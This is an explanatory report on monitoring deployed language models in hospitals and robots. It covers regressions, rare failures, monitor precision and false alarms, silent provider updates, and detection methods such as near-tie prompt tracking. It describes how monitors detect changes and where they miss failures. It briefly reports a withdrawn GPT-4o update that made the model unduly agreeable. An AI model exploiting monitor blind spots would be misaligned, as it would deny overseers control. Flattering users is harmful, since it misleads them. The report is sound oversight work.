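# Monitoring deployed language models for regressions and rare failures in healthcare and robotics

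## What is monitored and how it can fail

Post-deployment monitoring means measuring an AI system while people are relying on it. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) count any tracking, evaluation or data collection as monitoring once a system is at least partly in operation. They argue that testing before release is not enough because controlled conditions leave out much of what happens in real use. AI systems can also produce different outputs from the same input.

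Language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it, now do routine work in hospitals. At Stanford Medicine, ChatEHR lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's whole electronic record. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports 23,000 sessions in the first three months after its launch. AI scribes listen to consultations and draft the clinical notes. Language models have also begun to direct robots, including humanoids on car production lines.

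Operators of deployed language models worry about behavioural regressions and edge cases. A behavioural regression occurs when a deployed system does worse on something it used to handle. An edge case is a rare input or situation on which a system may fail even though it does well on average. Operators can detect a regression only by comparing the system's current behaviour with its past behaviour, while a single output may reveal an edge case.

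### The layers of a deployed system

What users call "the model" is usually a system with several parts. The weights are the billions of numbers that training sets. The system prompt is a standing instruction that the operator places before the user's input. Retrieval software fetches documents, such as a patient's old notes, and adds them to the input. Safety filters block or alter some requests and answers, and routing rules choose which of several models will respond. Users are also part of the system, since their wording and choice of data affect the output.

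*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes to a deployed language model by the layer where they happen. Changes to the model layer include new weights and quantization, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision. Changes to the system layer include edits to prompts, filters, retrieval, routing and the amount of computation allowed per answer, and can alter behaviour without changing the weights. At the surface layer, a provider's chatbot may behave differently from the programming interface that a hospital's software calls. A silent update is a change in behaviour that a provider makes at any layer without public notice.

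The software used to run a model can greatly affect its performance. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games with the standard testing software, and the same model scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its hidden reasoning from one call to the next, as Buntz reported in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (2026). The gap will not be the same size for clinical notes, which are very different from puzzle games.

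ChatEHR is a hospital example of these layers. One component selects parts of the record by date, type of visit and location. Another packs them efficiently into the model's input. A router then picks a model based on the length of the text. If the record exceeds the context window (the most text a model can take in at once), the software splits it into pieces and processes them in parallel. A fault in the splitting step would affect only patients with very long records. Users also choose the time range, so a clinician who sets it too short can get a misleading summary even when the system works correctly.

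A robot adds cameras, joint sensors, motors and control software to the parts that can fail. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie et al., 2026), an Anthropic study of language models controlling various robot bodies, found that the same model could look weak or strong depending on the body and on how the researchers connected the model to it. In one task, the researchers added a slowly growing error to the robot's movement commands to test whether the model would detect and correct it. A worn joint could have much the same effect without any change to the software.

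### How a language model comes to control a robot

A language model can plan a robot's actions. It takes in camera images and a request and writes steps such as "pick up the bracket" and "place it in the tray", and other software carries out each one. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model that orders the steps, passes motor control to a lower-level model, and follows live video to track progress and catch mistakes. Because the plan is in words, a person or a second program can inspect a step before the robot moves.

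The alternative is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) includes only models that generate control commands directly, not those that pick from a list of ready-made skills. Language models generate text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, trace the approach to RT-2, whose developers wrote robot actions as text tokens and trained an existing vision-language model on robot recordings and web data together. Such a scheme divides the possible values of each movement into numbered bins, and the model outputs a bin number in place of a word.

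Many later models attach a separate module that produces continuous movements. They also tend to output a chunk of future actions at once. In the notation of Kadam and Parsa, the model receives an observation *o*ₜ, made up of images, the instruction and the robot's own joint readings, and returns

*A*ₜ = [*a*ₜ, *a*ₜ₊₁, …, *a*ₜ₊ₕ₋₁],

a run of *H* actions. Chunks help because the model may compute only a few times a second while the robot needs tens of commands in that second. The price, for anyone monitoring it, is that the robot spends part of its time carrying out movements that the model computed from an older picture.

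Many systems use both routes. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. A planning model tracked the workflow, and a vision-language-action model moved the arms and hands. The trial reached a 96% success rate. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 noted in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts or the length of the trial, so outsiders cannot convert the 4% failure rate into failures per shift. An overall success rate also does not distinguish a wrong step in the plan from a right step that the arm performed badly, which is a reason to log the two models' outputs separately.

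General-purpose language models can also write the control code. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a simulated test in which each model practised a task five times, kept only its own notes and code, and was then tested on ten new scenes. In a similar deployment, the notes and code would be another thing to monitor.

### Three origins of failure

A deployed system can fail because the system changed, because the world changed, or because it had a weakness from the start that only a rare case exposes.

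A system can change after it has been checked. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) cites a study in which GPT-4 took the same radiology training examination twice, several months apart, and chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. GPT-4 is now an old model, a different answer can be a better one, and randomness in the outputs may explain part of the figure. Even so, a department that had checked the first set of answers could not have relied on that check for the second.

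The robotics example is easier to interpret because Berman and colleagues knew which model they were running. They compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 with its predecessor, Opus 4.6, on eleven navigation tasks with a four-legged robot. Opus 4.7 scored 3% on a task in which invisible walls blocked the way to a visible goal, down from 15% for Opus 4.6. It gained 24 points on correcting an incomplete turn and 11 on finding the way back from memory. The two models' averages across all eleven tasks were roughly equal, so an operator who approved the upgrade based on the average would have missed the regression on the invisible-wall task.

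A deployed model's answers can become wrong even if the model stays the same. Guan and colleagues give the example of revised clinical guidelines, after which the same patient findings call for a different label and a model that still gives the old one is wrong. This is known as concept drift. It is disputed how far other lessons from older medical software apply to language models. A conventional model trained to predict sepsis from one hospital's records tends to get worse as patients come to differ from those in the records. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, argue that the same decline can't be assumed in a general language model, because its developers did not train it for any one task or population. They still expect its performance to vary with prompts, settings and the state of medical knowledge. Their objection does not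 apply to the guideline example, because revised guidelines change the correct answer.

A change as small as a rearranged table may cause a robot to fail. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some vision-language-action models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene, and people in a working building make such changes every day.

Some weaknesses are present without any change to the system and show up mainly in certain situations. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied clinicians' comments on AI scribes in a large US hospital system. Clinicians complained of statements attributed to the wrong person, and some physicians reported that the software confused speakers when several people attended the visit. This error is much less likely in a consultation between one doctor and one patient. In the robot tests, the stronger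 models did reasonably well at writing code to make the four-legged robot stand up. When Berman and colleagues added starting positions in which the robot lay on its back, Opus 4.6 never got it to stand.

These origins overlap. A robot that fails after someone moves a lamp has had its surroundings change, but it also had a weakness that its tests missed. A stored set of test cases helps to tell the causes apart. If the same inputs now give worse outputs, the system has probably changed. If the stored cases still pass while live work gets worse, the world has more likely changed. If one output is bad and everything else is steady, that suggests an old weakness. Shah and colleagues use a version of this approach at Stanford, rerunning each automated task's test set whenever a vendor updates or retires the underlying model. They also periodically pull some of the test patients' records again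 and compare them with the originals, which exposes faults in retrieval and changes in how staff write things down.

### Measuring how well a monitor detects failure

Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 AI-drafted notes, of which 100 contain a serious error. The numbers here are invented.

| | Serious error | No serious error | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
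| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

In a sample of 10,000 outputs, 100 are failures and 9,900 are sound. Sensitivity is the share of failures that set off an alarm. The monitor catches 90 of the 100, so its sensitivity is 90%. Specificity is the share of sound outputs that pass without an alarm, which is 9,405 of 9,900, or 95%. The other 495 sound outputs set off false alarms, a false-alarm rate of 5%. Alarm precision is the share of alarms that correspond to real failures. It is only 90 of 585, or about 15%, so the monitor raises more than five false alarms for every true one despite its high sensitivity and specificity.

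The cause is the rarity of failure. With sensitivity *s*, false-alarm rate *f* and a share *p* of outputs that are wrong,

alarm precision = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The same monitor would reach 67% if one note in ten had a serious error, but it would fall below 2% if one in a thousand did.

Low precision can be a deliberate choice. One of Stanford's automated tasks screens records for surgical site infections. Shah and colleagues designed it for high sensitivity and low specificity, with a target that trained reviewers confirm an infection in 10% of the cases they judge, which means nine cases without a confirmed infection for each one with. The same arithmetic applies to screening for model errors.

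Precision is also easier to measure than sensitivity, because someone already looks at the alarms. Measuring sensitivity requires searching the cases that raised no alarm. User complaints are a poor substitute for that search. In the scribe study, only 467 of 50,123 encounters had written feedback, and 415 of 470 physicians left none. Dai and colleagues note that physicians may correct an error without reporting it.

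Detection delay is the time, or the number of cases, between the start of a failure and the alarm. If an update raises the rate of serious errors from 1% to 3% and the alarm comes 2,000 notes later, the system will have produced about 40 extra faulty notes. Shorter delays matter for robots. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 locates key events in video with an average error of 0.96 seconds, and an arm moving at half a metre a second travels nearly half a metre in that time.

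Most monitors produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but also raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, and AUROC is the area under it. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen sound output, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. AUROC does not depend on how rare failures are, so when they are rare, a monitor with a high AUROC can still have low precision, meaning that most of its alarms are false.

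AUROC can miss a real decline in a medical model because it measures only how well the model ranks patients by risk. Guan and colleagues cite a nine-year study of models that predict acute kidney injury. The models continued to rank patients about as well as before, but their predicted risks drifted away from the actual injury rates.

### Checking one output and watching the system

Checking whether a single clinical note is wrong is different from checking whether notes are getting worse over time. Safety filters and clinicians who read drafts before signing them check individual notes, and a judge model (a language model that grades another model's outputs) can do so too. In a robot, the equivalent is a detector that runs while the arm is moving. All of these checks must be fast enough to stop an output before it does harm.

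Watching the system over time means comparing groups of outputs. Guan and colleagues write the basic rule as an alarm when

*m*(*f*; *D*ₜ) < *m*(*f*; *D*ᵥₐₗ) − *δ*,

where *m* is a measure such as accuracy, *f* is the model, *D*ₜ is recent data with known right answers, *D*ᵥₐₗ is the data from the original validation and *δ* is the drop the operator will tolerate. Where right answers are missing, the monitor can only compare the pattern of recent inputs or outputs with an earlier pattern. That reveals a change without showing that it did harm, and *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) accordingly treats change in the data and loss of performance as separate questions. It adds that an average can hide a decline in one group of patients. Checks on the model's version, repeated test sets and statistical alarms on live data all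 belong to this side of the work.

Checking for regressions can't replace checking individual outputs, or vice versa. Shah and colleagues found an average of 2.49 claims unsupported by the patient's record in a July 2025 sample of ChatEHR's summaries, and 2.33 in a later sample from September to December. These averages show no sign of a decline in quality, but they can't help a clinician identify which sentence in a particular summary is wrong.

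Counting the verdicts on single outputs provides evidence about the system. Kellogg and colleagues imagine a hospital that uses one model to summarise hospital stays, draft visit notes and write discharge instructions. Each task produces occasional complaints about missing information, too few to reveal a pattern on their own. When the hospital pools the complaints, it finds that they come from inputs above a certain length, and it fixes all three tasks by shortening the text before it reaches the model.

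## Why rare cases matter and how hard they are to see

Average accuracy counts every error equally, although some errors do far more harm than others. If *p*ₖ is the share of cases of type *k*, *e*ₖ the error rate on them and *h*ₖ the harm that one error does, then

expected harm per case = Σ *p*ₖ*e*ₖ*h*ₖ,

while the average error rate is only Σ *p*ₖ*e*ₖ. Take an invented chatbot. Routine questions make up 99% of its work, and it gets 2% of them wrong at a cost of one unit of harm each. The other 1% are emergencies, where it is wrong half the time and each error costs 1,000 units. Its average error rate is about 2.5%, and emergencies account for more than 99% of the harm. An update that halved the routine errors but raised the emergency error rate to 60% would cut the average to 1.6% and increase the harm by about a fifth. Operators therefore need to measure edge-case precision separately.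 The term means how exactly a system does the right thing on rare cases, as opposed to its average performance.

Emergency records show a similar pattern. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 assign one of five urgency levels to each of 10,030 emergency department encounters. The model under-triaged 13.1% of them, rating them less urgent than the triage nurse had. It under-triaged 67.1% of the 1,185 patients at the most urgent level, who made up 12% of the sample but about 61% of the under-triaged cases.

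The nurses could see the patients and their vital signs, but the model could not. Nearly all of these errors were off by a single level, and someone at home would probably be told to go to an emergency department at either of the top two levels. Every patient in the sample was ill enough to be admitted to hospital. The most urgent patients would make up a smaller share of a general population, so the same weakness would affect the average even less.

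### Chatbots on emergencies and atypical cases

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) reports a test from that month using 60 written cases in 16 versions each. The versions varied the patient's race and gender, obstacles to getting care, and whether someone had played down the symptoms. Physicians had agreed on the right answers, using a four-step scale from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department immediately. Of the 480 responses to cases with a single right answer, 9.0% were under-triaged, meaning they recommended less urgent care than the physicians had. Among the 64 of those responses that were to emergencies, 33 (51.6%) were under-triaged.

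Those 64 responses covered two conditions. The service under-triaged a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. It made no errors in 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, which the researchers had added as textbook emergencies. Pooling all six conditions would lower the rate to 17%, so the headline figure depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers picked. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes an asthma case in which the service listed early warning signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting.

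OpenAI objected that people use the service in conversations with follow-up questions, DHInsights reported. The researchers replied that real patients describe their symptoms less clearly than the test cases did. According to Pulse Today, OpenAI also said it continuously updates the model, so the January results may not describe the current service.

The format of the test also affects the measured failure rate. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested six other models on the original 60 cases. On the asthma and ketoacidosis cases, under-triage was 17% with the original exam-style prompt, 50% when the case was written as a patient would write it and the model answered freely, and 21% when the same message asked for a single letter. Many of the free answers told the patient to be seen that day and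 to go to the emergency department if a certain sign appeared, which was scored as one level too low. A physician who reviewed 15 disputed answers chose a level within the benchmark's accepted range for only six. The models did badly in every format on the asthma case without test results, but the physician did not agree with the benchmark's classification of that case as requiring an emergency visit.

 

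Some failures depended on details that should not have mattered. One case in the ChatGPT Health study described a patient with suicidal thoughts who had identified a method. The service showed its crisis message in all 16 versions without test results and in none of the 16 that included laboratory values and vital signs. A tester who tried only versions without test results would have concluded that the safeguard worked.

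Average scores can also mislead a hospital that is choosing between models or prompts. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gave 11 models 269 patient messages that revealed each case in stages. It scored each reply on which of four actions it took, which were asking for more information, advising self-care, recommending ordinary care and recommending urgent care. The main score, macro-F1, gives the four actions equal weight, however common each one is. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 44.5 to 63.4, the best of any model, but its misses among the 51 urgent messages rose from 8 to 12. With the same instruction, GPT-5.5 missed the fewest urgent messages, 5, but scored only 50.3. Haiku's four extra misses could be chance, but a hospital looking only at the main score would not have known to investigate them.

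### Robots in altered surroundings

For robots, researchers can create the unusual conditions on purpose. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten vision-language-action models on simulated tabletop tasks, changing one aspect of the scene at a time. The table gives success rates in percent for four of the models. The mean covers all seven kinds of change, including background and sensor noise.

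| Model | Unchanged | Camera moved | Robot's starting pose | Wording | Lighting | Object layout | Mean of seven changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 77.1 | 72.9 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 70.4 | 55.9 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 70.3 | 63.0 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 34.3 | 46.4 |

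π0 beats π0-fast by almost nine points in the unchanged scene and trails it by about 50 when the camera moves. Even the mean across changes hides a lot, since π0 averages 56% but succeeds only 7% of the time from a new starting pose. The fairly good results for wording are also misleading. When Fei and colleagues changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task. They had tolerated rewording partly because they were ignoring the words.

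Newer models have fixed some of these weaknesses. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lost less than two points to each of lighting, background and sensor noise, but it lost 21.3 points when the objects moved and 78.8 when the camera moved.

*Towards Pose-Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language-Action Models* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains why the camera matters so much. Developers usually adapt a model to a particular robot with a few dozen demonstrations, all filmed from one position, and the model learns that position along with the task. Turning the camera by 5° shifts the target by 21 pixels in an image 256 pixels wide, and the arm reaches for the wrong place. Moving the robot's base by a few centimetres has a similar effect. The standard simulator hides this second fault because it reports positions relative to the room,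 so a displaced robot still receives the correct target.

Physical tests show large losses as well. *Training-Time Partial Visual Evidence in World-Action Models* (Ding, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied robot models that also learn to predict future video. In 1,500 physical trials, the standard version averaged 15.3% success across four visual changes, and a version trained with parts of its images covered averaged 68.0%. In simulation, the two versions scored 74.9% and 80.2% against familiar backgrounds, but 7.6% and 58.1% against new ones. Testing only against familiar backgrounds would have shown a gap of about 5 points between the versions and missed the 50-point gap against new ones.

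These experiments measure how badly a model does after a change, but not how often the change happens. If someone knocked π0's camera out of place for one task in 200, its overall success rate would fall only from 94.2% to 93.8%. New changes also keep occurring in working buildings, such as when a technician remounts a camera after maintenance or a mobile robot docks slightly off its mark. In clinics, they come from new treatments and revised guidelines.

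The Good-Turing rule estimates the chance that the next case will be of a new type by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the number of cases so far. If a log of 10,000 robot tasks contains 40 kinds of situation that occurred only once, about 0.4% of the next tasks will be of a kind not in the log. This estimate assumes the surroundings stay the same, so a changing workplace will produce more new situations.

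### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each case, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives the rule of three, *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A hundred clean cases rule out failure rates above about 3%, and about 30,000 rule out rates above 1 in 10,000. If one failure turns up, the requirement rises to about 47,000 cases. At five minutes a note, reviewing 30,000 notes would take 2,500 hours, and the count starts again if the provider changes the model.

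To measure how often a system fails on patients with a particular condition, a hospital can count only cases of that condition. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 such cases with no failures. If one patient in 1,000 has the condition, the hospital will see about 300,000 patients before it has enough cases.

The cases must also be independent. ChatGPT Health responded correctly to 128 textbook emergencies, but these were variations on four conditions. Counting them as 128 independent cases would put the failure rate below 2.3%, while counting each condition as one case gives an upper bound of 53% by the exact formula. Repeating a test on the same patient adds even less information. Heerschap and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 five simulated patients with a rare clotting disorder, 20 times each, so the 100 outputs covered only five patients. The model named the disorder as the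 main diagnosis in 6 of the 100 outputs, though the misses are understandable because doctors usually need blood tests to diagnose it.

### Why most alarms are false

Automated monitors can check far more outputs than people can, but a larger share of their alarms are false when failures are rarer. The note-checking monitor in the earlier example, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, had an alarm precision of about 15% when 1% of outputs were failures. If only 0.5% are failures, it catches 450 of the 500 failures in 100,000 outputs and raises 4,975 false alarms. Its precision falls to 450 / 5,425, or about 8%, so reviewers read about 12 alarms for each failure they find.

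For half its alarms to be real at the same sensitivity, the monitor would need a specificity of about 99.5%. Alternatively, the original monitor could be applied only to a group of cases where failures are more common. If 5% of those cases were failures, its precision would be 49%, but it would miss any failures outside that group.

A robot monitor raises false alarms faster because it checks so often. At ten checks a second and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check, it averages one false alarm every 100 seconds, or 288 in an eight-hour shift. If the checks were independent, a one-minute task with no faults would have a 45% chance of at least one false alarm. Ten checks a second is realistic, since *RC-NF* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that responds within 100 milliseconds.

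In practice, successive checks are correlated, because two camera images taken a tenth of a second apart are almost the same. Correlation leaves the average number of false alarms unchanged but bunches them together. If each false alarm persists for 20 checks in a row, the operator gets one two-second interruption about every 33 minutes, or roughly 14 in a shift. Correlation also makes real failures easier to miss. Ten independent checks that each catch a failure half the time would all miss it about once in 1,000 tries. If all ten rely on the same view and so succeed or fail together, they miss it half the time. The detector in *SAFE* (2025) limits false alarms by setting its threshold for the whole task, so that at most a chosen share of successful runs triggers any alarm, provided new runs resemble earlier ones.

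### Comparison with clinicians and conventional robots

Doctors miss rare emergencies too, and a conventional robot on a fixed path will miss a part that someone has moved. A high failure rate on rare cases therefore does not show that an AI system is worse than what it replaces. The triage studies above cannot show whether AI is worse than clinicians, because they used clinicians' judgments as the answer key and did not test clinicians on the same terms. The physician in Fraile Navarro and colleagues' study often disagreed with the key, which suggests that people would not score perfectly either, but the sample was small and deliberately difficult.

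A fair comparison would give clinicians and the model the same cases, information and chance to ask questions. Judges would then grade the answers without knowing which came from the model. If the hospital would use the model to draft or advise, the comparison should also include clinicians working with it. The results would need to be reported separately for each kind of rare case.

Such a study is only practical if it deliberately includes many rare cases. Distinguishing a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 2 in 1,000 takes about 23,500 cases on each side, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. If the researchers select difficult cases on which one side fails 10% of the time and the other 20%, about 200 on each side are enough. They can then weight the results by how often such cases occur in practice.

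The equivalent for robots is to run both machines in the same workspace with the same displaced camera and moved parts. The researchers should record what each machine does when it fails, because a robot that stops and one that keeps reaching for the wrong place can have the same success rate.

Even if a model failed only as often as clinicians do, it could pose a greater risk because it can repeat one mistake at every hospital that uses it. Different clinicians make different mistakes, and a colleague may catch them. One of Heerschap and colleagues' simulated patients had back pain, leg weakness and bowel incontinence, and was recorded at the most urgent level. GPT-5.2 rated him one level too low in all 20 runs.

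## Detecting that the model behind a service has changed

When many hospitals use the same hosted model, a change by its provider reaches all of them at once, and they may not hear about it. If a hospital buys an AI scribe, the scribe's vendor may call the model through a cloud host, which gets it from the developer, and each of these companies can change something. A robot maker has the same problem if its robots send camera images to a hosted planning model. If the model is stored on the robot, the maker can check the model file for changes by computing its hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file does.

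Abraham and Bucknall count a change in a service's behaviour as a silent update unless the provider links it to a named version and a date. This definition includes an unannounced edit to a safety filter and excludes new weights with an entry in the release notes.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, then withdrew it within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that the model was called GPT-4o throughout. Users could not tell which version they had, and researchers who had tested the model a few days earlier could not tell whether their results still applied.

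### Aliases and snapshots

A snapshot is a fixed version of a model whose name never points to another version. An alias is a name that the provider can redirect to a newer version. The alias deepseek-chat went through ten documented releases in 19 months. DeepSeek published release notes for these updates, but any software that called the alias got a new model each time without a change to its own code.

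A model's name may not show whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. According to Anthropic's documentation, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a fixed snapshot. Microsoft lets customers who use OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud choose one of three update policies for each deployment. The deployment can move to each new default version, move only when its current version retires, or never move, in which case it stops working at retirement. Fixing the version therefore gives a hospital time to test the next one, but only until the current version retires.

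The same model can also behave differently on different hosts. Abraham and Bucknall note that Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service does not apply. Of the seven hosts they examined, only Together AI published the numerical precision at which it runs each model.

Even a dated snapshot does not keep the whole system constant. Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names, 69,600 times in total, between March and May 2026. They recorded the "system fingerprint", a code that OpenAI returned with each answer to identify the configuration that produced it. The steadiest snapshot, a GPT-4o version from May 2024, returned 37 different codes, and the most common one accounted for only 18.8% of its answers. The other three dated snapshots returned between 77 and 163 codes. OpenAI does not explain exactly what the code covers, and a new one might mean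 only that the same weights ran on different hardware. The counts therefore show frequent changes behind a fixed name, but they do not measure whether the answers got better or worse.

### What providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard, published in August 2026, measures how much outsiders can find out about changes to the model behind a service. It has 29 questions for companies that serve their own models and four more for hosts. The nine providers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8. The table gives some of the results.

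| What the provider does | Providers out of nine |
| --- | --- |
| Offers versioned or dated model names | 9 |
| Publishes safety results as numbers | 7 |
| Documents a snapshot that customers can pin | 5 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot in its safety evaluation | 1 |
| Lets outsiders match the served model to its evaluation | 0 |

In its safety report on GPT-5, OpenAI gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not say which snapshot it tested. Customers call dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, so they cannot tell from the report whether the results apply to the version they use. Anthropic came closest to matching the evaluated model to the released one. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, although some of the figures on dangerous capabilities are the highest across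 several internal versions. Outsiders still cannot confirm that the weights, system prompt and filters now in use are the ones Anthropic evaluated.

One person did all the scoring. A co-author then checked whether the cited evidence supported each score but did not score the providers independently. We therefore don't know how closely two raters would agree, and small differences between providers may not mean much. The zero in the last row is more reliable because Abraham and Bucknall looked for counterexamples to every question on which all the providers scored zero. A low score reflects a lack of public evidence and does not show that a company changes its models more often than others.

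Better identification is technically possible. The host Replicate labels each deployment with a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. For closed models, Ristea and Mavroudis propose running the model inside secure hardware that signs each answer with proof of the configuration used. This requires cooperation from the provider, as well as equipment that does not yet exist at commercial scale, so for now customers have to look for changes by testing the service from outside.

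### Prompts on the edge between two answers

One way to detect a model change using few tokens is to find prompts for which the model is almost undecided between two answers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of this method called Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), which needs only the text that the service returns.

A language model gives each possible next token *i* a score *z*ᵢ and converts the scores into probabilities:

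*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

The temperature *T* controls how random the choice is. At a low temperature, the model almost always picks the token with the highest score, unless two tokens are tied for it.

If two tokens are tied and an update raises the score of one by 0.05, that token's probability rises from 50% to about 51% at a temperature of 1, and detecting the change would take thousands of samples. At a temperature of 0.01, the probability rises to 99.3%, and a handful of samples would be enough. If the token had already been ahead by a full point, the model would have picked it nearly every time at the lower temperature both before and after the update, so the test would not have detected the change.

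Chauvin and colleagues express this as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). The signal is the effect of a small change in the weights on the output probabilities, and the noise is the randomness of sampling. With only two tokens in contention, their formula reduces to

SNR² = *p*(1 − *p*)*g*² / *T*²,

where *p* is the probability of one token and *g* is how strongly the change moves the gap between the two scores. With an exact tie, *p* is ½ at every temperature, so SNR² equals *g*²/4*T*² and grows without limit as *T* approaches zero. If one token leads by Δ, *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks roughly as exp(−Δ/*T*). That is faster than *T*² shrinks, so the ratio falls to zero. The result for ties requires the change to move the two scores by different amounts, which almost any change to the weights would do.

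Exact ties should be vanishingly rare in theory. They turn up in practice because computers round the scores, and because small variations between runs can put either of two close tokens ahead. B3IT uses them as follows:

1. Send a large number of very short prompts, three times each, at the lowest temperature the service allows. Keep the prompts that produce more than one answer.
2. Send each of these prompts 50 times and record how often each first token appears.
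3. At every later check, send five of the prompts three times each and compare the first tokens with the record.

B3IT compares answers using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new frequencies. If a prompt used to give two answers equally often and now gives only one, the distance is 0.5. Three samples are too few to detect a change from a single prompt, since an unchanged model would give the same answer three times in a row a quarter of the time. It would do this on all five prompts only about once in 1,000 checks, so B3IT averages the distance across prompts.

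In laboratory tests on nine small open-weight models, B3IT reached an AUROC of 0.9. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The best earlier text-only test reached 0.61 at about the same cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88.

They then looked for near-tied prompts on 131 commercial endpoints, where an endpoint is one model served by one provider. After trying 1,000 prompts on each endpoint, they found at least one near-tied prompt on 73% of them. The figure rose to 78% with 2,000 prompts and with models that had to reason before answering. The sample consisted of cheap endpoints, so the share could differ for the more expensive models that a hospital might use. B3IT could not work on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the model's first token was not visible.

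The live monitoring checked 53 endpoints from an earlier set once a day for 23 days. Eight changed and stayed changed for at least four days. Together AI confirms one case in its public change log, in which it redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a newer one with 14 billion. Most of the others have no independent confirmation, and nobody knows how many changes the test missed. Hourly checks would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year.

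A change can also break the near-ties, so the operator may have to search for new prompts after each alarm. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using the same prompts for every model, but each check takes 800 short requests instead of 15. In the paper's controlled tests, the next hourly check caught changes of model family, model version, serving software and numerical precision. Detecting a temperature change from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks.

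### Tracking log probabilities

Some services return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the text, usually as logarithms. These carry much more information than the chosen token alone. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" repeatedly, ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities. The numbers vary slightly even when the model has not changed, because the service processes each request alongside different traffic and on different machines. The test therefore compares averages from two periods:

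*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*ā*ᵢ(before) − *ā*ᵢ(after)|,

where *ā*ᵢ is the average log probability of token *i* and *n* is the number of tokens seen. To judge whether *S* is large, the test shuffles all the responses into two random groups many times and recalculates it. If hardly any of the shuffles gives a value as large as the real one, the model has probably changed.

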